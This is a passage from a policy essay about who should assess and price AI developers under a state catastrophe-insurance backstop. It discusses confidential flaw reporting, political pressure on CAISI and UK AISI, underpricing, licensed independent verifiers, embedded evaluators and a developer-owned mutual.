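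### What aviation did about it

Aviation has 50 years of experience with this problem. In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood their approach instructions and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

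The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975 and promised pilots some protection from punishment. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA staff read each report, call the sender if they need more detail, and remove anything that identifies the people involved before adding the report to a public database. The FAA's rules forbid it from using the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who files promptly after an unintentional violation can usually avoid a fine or suspension even if the FAA learns of the violation from someone else. NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

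The FAA itself concluded that a promise of leniency would work better if someone else received the reports, which supports the candour argument. The FAA still inspects airlines and punishes violations it discovers by other means, so a regulator can encourage confessions without giving up enforcement.

AI developers would be harder to protect than pilots. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but with only six developers, the description of a flaw would often reveal who had reported it. The developer would have to rely on legal limits on how the underwriter could use the report. But if the underwriter could never act on a known flaw, it would be selling cover at a price it knew to be wrong.

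A deadline would be a reasonable compromise. The institute could keep a reported flaw from the underwriter for 30 days, and pass it on only if the developer had not repaired it by then. In the example, the state would bear about $1.7 million of extra expected loss during the month, which is worth accepting because the developer might otherwise not report the flaw. The protection should not cover incidents that harm anyone, just as the FAA's does not cover accidents. It would cover a test model that reached the internet and did no damage, but not OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

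Customers cooperate with insurers even though insurers set the price, which gives insurers another reply to the candour argument. Hartford Steam Boiler began selling insurance together with regular boiler inspections in 1866, and nuclear insurers' engineers still visit the plants whose premiums they adjust. Customers let inspectors in because the inspectors' advice prevents accidents, because customers bear part of any loss, and because they can lose their cover if they hide a material fact.

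The reply works well for boilers, because an inspector can see a crack whether or not the owner mentions it. But with a model, the engineer who stumbled on a flaw may be the only person who knows about it. The customer's other motives are also weaker under a backstop, since the state pays the largest losses and would find it hard to refuse to pay victims because a developer had lied. Insurers' experience is therefore reassuring about faults that testers can find themselves, but much less so about those they rely on developers to reveal.

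### Political pressure on CAISI

A developer will nearly always want its assessor to be lenient. A government might want the assessor to be lenient towards a national champion, or harsh towards a company it dislikes. CAISI's leadership has changed more than once in the past year, and at least one of the changes apparently had to do with the administration's view of a particular developer.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead the centre. According to Transformer, the White House removed him four days into the job, in part because of its antipathy towards Anthropic. MeriTalk cites a *Washington Post* report that Burns lost the post after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which Burns was still being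 onboarded when the department selected Chris Fall, and an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve.

If the first two accounts are right, Anthropic would have had good reason to distrust a premium that depended on CAISI. The administration had already declared the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", and in June the government forced it to withdraw two models. In the earlier example of graded premiums, moving from the standard grade to the high-risk grade would cost a developer about $17 million a year. Even if CAISI's engineers graded Anthropic honestly, the company could reasonably suspect that they had not.

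Fall resigned in July, after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and that a Commerce official said Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. Representative Ro Khanna warned about the vacancy in August, in a statement distributed by Targeted News Service, and there was still no permanent director in November. An acting director can run tests well, but will find it harder than a permanent one to refuse a request from the White House.

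Administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model reviews while they put the president's new AI order into effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies. The instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some secrecy about test results in these areas is sensible, since a detailed report of how a model attacks a network would help criminals.

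But on 17 July the agency published a review of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models CAISI compared it with. If CAISI publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models but not those of American ones, then, intentionally or not, it protects American companies, which are the ones a backstop would insure.

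Some of CAISI's supporters also want it to help American companies. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) includes a letter in which the Republican senator asks the White House to let the centre publish again. Budd praises its staff as a trusted resource for America's leading AI companies, and values its warnings about Chinese models because they help businesses avoid unsafe products. Although these are good reasons to fund the centre, they don't give an insurer grounds to trust its view of an American developer.

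By the autumn the White House was more involved in running CAISI. Reuters, citing The Information, reports that commerce secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios around April to co-manage it, and that the three officials due to move to the White House would report to them. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November, two former officials said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

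Critics told the AP they feared that the centre's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the tech industry. Others argued that closeness to the president could bring it more prominence, and perhaps more money. The second view deserves weight because an assessor is of little use if its findings are ignored, and CAISI's tests apparently had little influence on the June decision about Anthropic's models. But the White House can receive the results early without supervising the people who produce them. An informal arrangement is especially bad for insurance, because a developer disputing its grade might never learn who had seen the draft.

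### UK AISI's place in government

UK AISI has been through less upheaval, but it too belongs to a government that wants AI investment. Since 2023, the institute and its predecessor team have been part of the science and technology department, which also promotes the AI industry. In July 2025 the department signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered possible investment in British data centres and closer research with the institute. An official negotiating such an investment would not welcome a finding that the company's models were too dangerous to insure.

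The planned move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet would separate the institute from that department, but a prime minister also wants investment. Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, already advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer describes such links as one reason UK AISI has more influence across government than CAISI does. They are useful to a testing body, but if the institute became an assessor, someone who helped decide how to attract AI companies would also help decide what those companies should pay.

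The United States faced this conflict in nuclear power. Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted the industry and regulated its safety. Congress broke it up because critics no longer trusted it to do both, and gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Some members of Congress have considered a similar move for CAISI. Transformer reports that there has been talk of moving it to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth.

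### Would the state charge enough?

Even an impartial assessor can't ensure a fair price, because the state has its own reasons to undercharge. It may want to help a national industry compete with foreign rivals, and it may not have to cover any losses for decades. In the nuclear-style example, if the government charged for a one in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster when the true chance was one in 100, it would give the industry a hidden subsidy of nearly $240 million a year.

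American flood insurance is a cautionary example because the federal government maps flood risk in detail but for decades charged many homeowners far less than the maps implied. Congress ordered steep increases in 2012, then delayed or reversed many of them in 2014 after homeowners protested. In 2017 it cancelled $16 billion that the programme owed the Treasury. Congress had overruled the prices, so better maps would not have prevented this.

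Accounting rules make the temptation worse. American agencies must record the expected cost of a loan guarantee when they issue it, but they generally record insurance only as cash comes in and goes out. An underpriced AI backstop would therefore look profitable every year until it had to pay for a disaster.

The state could also set premiums too high, to punish a company or raise money. The developer would complain at once, whereas no one has much reason to complain about a premium that is too low.

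### Safeguards

Each of these safeguards deals with a different source of bias, and an assessor would probably need all of them.

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A law that creates the assessor and sets its duties | A minister can redirect or silence the institute by instruction | Legislators can still cut its budget |
| A fixed term for the director | A government can remove a director over a result or a former employer | American courts may not uphold it |
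| Separate teams for helping and grading | Testers grade their own repairs, and developers hide flaws | Both teams answer to the same director |
| Published methods | Officials or developers can change a test to suit the result | Some tests must stay secret |
| Appeals | The assessor can treat a disfavoured developer unfairly | No developer will appeal against a grade that is too good |
| A compulsory fee in place of gifts | A company can withdraw its money after a bad result | Companies may bargain over the fee |

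The AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI legal status, which Transformer expects would protect it somewhat from political influence. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. It would not make CAISI an insurance assessor, so Congress would still have to specify who could see a grade before it was final and bar anyone outside the assessor from changing it.

Fixed terms are harder to secure in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions will significantly erode neutral oversight by independent agencies. One of them, *Slaughter*, arose from the president's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. A law that let the president remove CAISI's director only for misconduct might not survive a challenge. Congress could instead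 require the president to publish the reasons for a dismissal, and keep existing grades in force until a successor had reviewed them. This would at least make it harder to fire a director quietly over a single result.

The team that helps developers and the team that grades them would have to work separately in practice. The helping team would keep its own records, and the grading team could see a reported flaw only after the repair deadline. Staff should not move between the teams during a policy year. Separation would duplicate some work and raise the cost, and a small centre like CAISI might not have enough specialists in biology or hacking to fill both teams.

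The assessor could publish its scoring rules and pass marks while keeping the test questions secret, as examination boards do. The White House has been reluctant to publish even that much about its own testing scheme. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

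Developers would appeal only the grades they thought too harsh, so appeals wouldn't correct grades that were too lenient. Over several years, the assessor might learn that it could avoid legal challenges by grading leniently. An outside team that retested a random sample of models, including those with good grades, would reduce that incentive.

None of this would stop a treasury from undercharging, but Britain's economic forecasting suggests a remedy. Chancellors used to publish the Treasury's own forecasts, which critics suspected of being too optimistic for political reasons. Since 2010 the Office for Budget Responsibility has made the official forecasts, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee can veto the appointment or dismissal of its chair. The chancellor still decides how much to tax and spend. An AI assessor and its actuaries could likewise publish an expected loss for the whole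 backstop without revealing anything about any one developer. The treasury could still charge less than that in total, but it would have to announce the difference as a subsidy.

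## How could the work be divided among the institutes, insurers and other assessors?

Publishing an expected loss for the whole backstop would keep the technical estimate separate from the decision about what to charge. For the rest of the work, a government could have an institute underwrite developers by itself, grade them confidentially while a finance body sets the price, or write test standards and check the private assessors who apply them.

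To compare these designs, imagine a developer called Larch that applies in January for the state's layer of cover. Its new model can break into a well-protected network without help, though its safeguards are good. The previous autumn, an intruder used a stolen staff password to reach the systems where Larch keeps its model weights. A fair premium would be $60 million a year, but whoever sets the price charges $20 million. Two years later, criminals steal the weights and use the model to shut down hospitals, and the state pays $15 billion.

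| | Institute underwrites | Institute grades, finance body prices | Licensed assessors test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Institute | Finance body, using the institute's pass mark | Finance body, using the assessor's report |
| Price | Institute | Finance body | Insurers for their layers, finance body for the state's |
| Conditions during the policy | Institute sets and checks them | Institute checks them, finance body enforces them | Assessor checks them, insurers and finance body enforce them |
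| Whether a loss qualifies | Minister, on the institute's report | Minister, on the institute's report | Minister, on the institute's report |
| Who sees Larch's evidence | Institute | Institute sees everything, finance body sees a grade and reasons | Assessor sees everything, institute sees its reports |
| Who answers for the $20 million | Institute | Institute for the grade, finance body for the base rate | Assessor with its licence, insurers with their money, finance body for the state's layer |

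### The institute underwrites

Larch would deal only with the institute. The institute's hacking team would know how capable the model was, its security engineers would read the report on the stolen password, and together they could conclude that a model this dangerous needed stronger security. The institute could use classified findings to set the premium without having to explain them to an outsider. If Larch gave the model new tools in June, the institute could retest it and change the premium without waiting for another body to agree.

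Legislators would also know whom to question about the $20 million. But the institute would probably have to investigate the theft too, since few other public bodies could reconstruct what the model did. Its investigators might then find that their own colleagues had dismissed the break-in. The United States keeps its air crash investigators outside the agency that regulates airlines partly because they may have to blame the regulator. An institute that underwrote would need a separate investigator for the same reason. It would also need actuaries and claims specialists, whom neither institute appears to employ. Developers would have the most to lose by confiding in an institute with this role.

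### The institute grades and a finance body sets the price

Larch would still show the institute everything, but the institute would send the finance body only a grade and a short explanation. The finance body would combine these with its own base rate and send Larch a bill, much as the FDIC turns examiners' grades into a bank's insurance rate.

The obvious American candidate is the Federal Insurance Office, a part of the Treasury that monitors the insurance industry and helps to run the terrorism programme. Trout and colleagues want AI disaster scenarios added to that programme, as do Carpenter and colleagues. The states regulate insurers, so the office has little practice in judging individual companies. CSIS also points out that not even this office has a national picture of which AI losses American businesses can insure.

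In Britain, the Government Actuary's Department could calculate the backstop's expected loss, and HM Treasury could decide what to charge. The department's actuaries already advise the rest of government on public pensions and other matters. The Treasury already backs Pool Re, and other departments need its approval for unusual guarantees. Pricing AI catastrophes would be new to both.

If the $20 million charge later proved wrong, auditors could use the two bodies' records to investigate which one had made the mistake. Suppose the institute had put Larch in the standard grade and the finance body had set the charge for that grade at $20 million. If Larch belonged in a grade that paid three times as much, the institute made the mistake. If the grade was right but every developer was paying a third of what it should, the finance body made it. One disaster wouldn't be enough to tell, but auditors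 could review the grade and the charge separately because each body would have recorded its decision beforehand.

Some facts could also go unchecked. The institute might grade only the model and assume that the finance body had asked about break-ins, while the finance body assumed that the grade included security. Neither would then charge Larch for the stolen password. A list of what the grade covers, written before the first policy is issued, would easily prevent this.

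### What a pricing team can learn from a score

In Trout and colleagues' sketch of a backstop, the government could give private insurers summary scores from classified tests of how much a model helps with cyberattacks or with biological and other weapons. The idea is attractive because no private evaluator could produce these results.

Suppose an insurer learns only that Larch's model scored 7 out of 10 for help with biological weapons. The insurer doesn't know whether the testers left the safeguards on, whether a 7 is twice as dangerous as a 5 or hardly different, or how the other developers scored. If they all got 7, the insurer has no basis in the result for charging Larch a different price. If they all got 2, Larch should probably pay a good deal more, but the insurer can't tell how much more from the score alone.

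Trout and colleagues' account of underwriting suggests that a number alone would not be enough. They consider standard benchmarks useful for sorting applicants and spotting trends, but less useful for pricing cover for a particular system. Their underwriter would also ask how freely the system acts without a person's approval, who manages its risks and what powers they have, and what incidents and near misses the company has logged. In one of their examples, an agent that trades for a brokerage and one that summarises documents for a law firm might have the same model and safeguards, yet pose very different risks.

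The institute could give the pricing team an estimate of relative risk, which would be more useful than a score, without revealing how it ran the tests. It might report that, with safeguards on and leaving theft aside, Larch's model makes a biological attack between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to succeed as the average insured model does. If the average premium for that risk were $20 million and prices moved in proportion, Larch should pay between $30 million and $80 million.

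Secrecy would still be a problem, because Larch couldn't challenge a result it wasn't allowed to read, and an insurer without security clearance couldn't check it. A public finance body could get two or three actuaries cleared to read the full report, but private insurers would find this harder to arrange. Classified results are therefore probably more useful to a public team pricing the state's layer than to the insurers covering losses below it.

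### Licensed private assessors

If independent verification organisations (IVOs) did the testing, Larch's engineers might never meet the institute's staff. An IVO would examine Larch's model, security and management, and the institute would check that the IVO did this properly.

CSIS argues for IVOs because insurers don't know how a customer uses AI or whether the controls it describes exist. It thinks the other obstacles to insuring AI would be easier to remove once someone could verify these things. As a precedent, it cites a 2002 law that gives legal protection to makers of antiterrorism technology if their products pass government vetting. IVOs would need a standard to check against, so CSIS wants CAISI and NIST to combine the competing standards into a shared framework. The insurance firm AIUC already requires its customers, including the AI voice company ElevenLabs, to meet AIUC's own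 standard, with outside evaluations every quarter.

Checking a voice agent four times a year is much easier than judging whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon. An IVO for Larch would need the kind of people who now work at UK AISI, and would probably try to hire some of them.

The first IVO law, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs in a pilot. The act's text says the pilot begins on 1 October 2027, though CSIS gives the date as 1 July. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, after at most 15 months of operation, and the pilot closes in March 2031. Taking part is voluntary. A developer whose model passes can use that as evidence if someone sues it for injury or property damage of the kind the IVO checked for, but not if the state takes it to court. The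 developer loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a required correction.

Under the act, each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, with its own measurements and targets, and the department decides whether to approve the applicant. Different IVOs could therefore pass models on different standards, which is awkward for insurers. More helpfully, the act requires each IVO to have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, deployment or intended use.

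The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan, would have had CAISI license IVOs. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that it would also have required large frontier developers to use IVOs. According to CSIS, the draft applied to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and called for an assessment every six months. Transformer notes that developers would have had to hire a licensed auditor but would not have had to follow its recommendations.

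In July the draft's sponsors introduced a successor, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would give the licensing to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, appointed by the commerce secretary, so CAISI would lose the role it had in the draft. The bill has three sponsors from each party and went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has endorsed it. Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, which would require developers to let independent evaluators review their models routinely, according to the company's description in Ghaffary's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

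Under the FRONTIER Act, Larch would need an IVO if it had earned more than $5 billion over the previous three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A smaller company with an equally dangerous model would not need one, so the law wouldn't guarantee an examination of every developer the backstop covered. For companies that met both thresholds, the IVO could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and it would examine models used only internally. It would send its reports to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so Larch couldn't soften them first. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could restrict the model (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). These powers would fill most of the gaps in the institutes' voluntary agreements.

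The IVO's verdict would still be hard to turn into a price. Under the bill, a developer's precautions are acceptable if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model worth $100 billion a year to its users could pass with an expected loss of $1 billion a year, but the state's premium depends only on the loss. A pricing team would need the IVO to report the size of the risk separately.

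### Choosing a lenient assessor

If Larch could choose its own IVO, it would be tempted to pick the most lenient one. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, expects competition to make IVOs more lenient in the same way. The pressure would be worse because there are so few developers. If five IVOs shared six developers, most would have only one client, and giving that client a failing assessment could put them out of business.

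CSIS replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas IVOs would need a public licence. It also says that Connecticut's law and a pending Ohio bill bar an IVO's staff from working for or owning shares in the companies they verify. The section of Connecticut's act that sets up the pilot contains no such ban, but it requires applicants to submit their own conflict-of-interest policies and lets the commissioner remove an IVO that isn't independent.

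A government with enough expertise to police IVOs could still need them, because repeating some of an assessor's work takes fewer people than doing all of it. Weil, who doubts that licensing would work, goes too far in saying that such a government would have little need for IVOs. In the earlier staffing estimate, 24 rounds of tests a year occupied 26 testers, so an institute that repeated a quarter of those rounds would need six or seven, although it would still have to keep its own tests up to date.

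The FRONTIER Act would also punish leniency by revoking an IVO's licence if models it had verified proved insufficiently safe, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. But this exception gives an IVO a reason to list every weakness it can think of, and a pricing team that received 60 warnings about Larch might overlook the one about the stolen password. It would be better if Larch couldn't choose its IVO. The licensing body could assign IVOs at random and pay them from a common fund, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution auditors.

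Giving developers legal protection for passing creates a different problem. Under Ohio's bill, as CSIS describes it, courts would presume that a verified developer was not liable for the kind of harm the IVO had checked for, unless clear and convincing evidence showed serious misconduct. If a lenient IVO passed Larch, the hospitals would find it harder to win in court. Insurers and any backstop based on liability would then pay less, and Larch's premium could fall even though the danger to hospitals was the same.

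Weil would rather have insurers do the verifying, under compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money. Insurers could hire the same experts an IVO would. He concedes that this works only for losses insurers can pay. In the nuclear-style tower, the insurer of the first $500 million loses the same amount whether the disaster costs $5 billion or $40 billion, so it has little reason to study the difference. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the extreme risks. The state would still need its own technical advice for the layer it covers.

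### Assessors inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now work inside the companies they assess. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares these staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

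In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

At Larch, an evaluator with an employee's access to the company might have heard about the stolen password within days, while an insurer might not have learned of it until the policy came up for renewal. METR's position at both companies is also useful because METR may be able to judge the two rivals by the same standard.

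The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, because a bank can't refuse its examiners, while METR is at Anthropic with the company's agreement. Redactions are also a problem, as in developers' own safety reports. A backstop could require developers to let embedded evaluators send unredacted reports straight to the pricing team, which would also make publication delays matter much less. OpenAI's agreed scopes would be harder to work around. If none of the four groups has permission to examine how the company guards its weights, a pricing team could learn nothing about the risk of theft from their reports.

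### A mutual owned by developers

Developers could also insure one another. Trout argued in December 2025 that a single specialised insurer should cover a few major developers against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally it would be a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that its policyholders own. He doubts one will form without a carefully designed insurance mandate. The mandate would bar "pure captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because they depend too much on the parent to restrain it.

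The argument is that developers take too little care on their own. Each pays the full cost of its safety research, while its rivals share the benefits. A disaster at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power. The company most willing to race ahead is also likely to underestimate the danger most. An insurer that covered the whole industry would gain from shared research and from restraining the most reckless company.

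One objection to a mutual is that it would be assessing its own members. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that no single policyholder would control the board. He cites Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual that covers American nuclear plants, and credits insurers with much of the more than tenfold fall in critical safety incidents at those plants.

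This is a good answer for comparisons between members. If the mutual undercharged Larch by $40 million a year, the other five developers would each bear $8 million, so they would have good reason to insist on a stricter grade. But all six would gain if the state undercharged for its own layer. In the nuclear-style tower, the industry's pool pays no more than $13 billion and the members have no money at stake above that, so a mutual could grade its members honestly against one another and still play down the risk of a $40 billion disaster.

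Competition would also be a bigger problem than in nuclear power. Many nuclear operators sell electricity in different regions, so one often gains little from another's troubles. AI developers sell to the same customers, and Trout himself describes them as being in a race in which the winner takes most of the market. Larch would hesitate to describe an unreleased model to an insurer whose board included its rivals, and those rivals might want to charge it a high premium. American law would stop the mutual from arbitrarily excluding Larch, but might not stop it from making membership expensive. Trout and colleagues want the mutual to work with ordinary insurers and reinsurers, as the nuclear one does. If those firms had money at stake, they would have a reason to check that the grades were fair.

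Trout's fallback is a joint-underwriting company, such as American Nuclear Insurers. The government would make catastrophe cover compulsory and more or less force insurers to offer it through a shared pool. He expects higher premiums and worse relations with developers than under a mutual. But Larch's rivals would not be judging it, which may justify these drawbacks in an industry this competitive. The pool's inspectors and the institute's testers could also grade Larch separately. If the testers rated the model as well guarded and the inspectors disagreed because they had read about the stolen password, the finance body would know what to ask before it charged $20 million.
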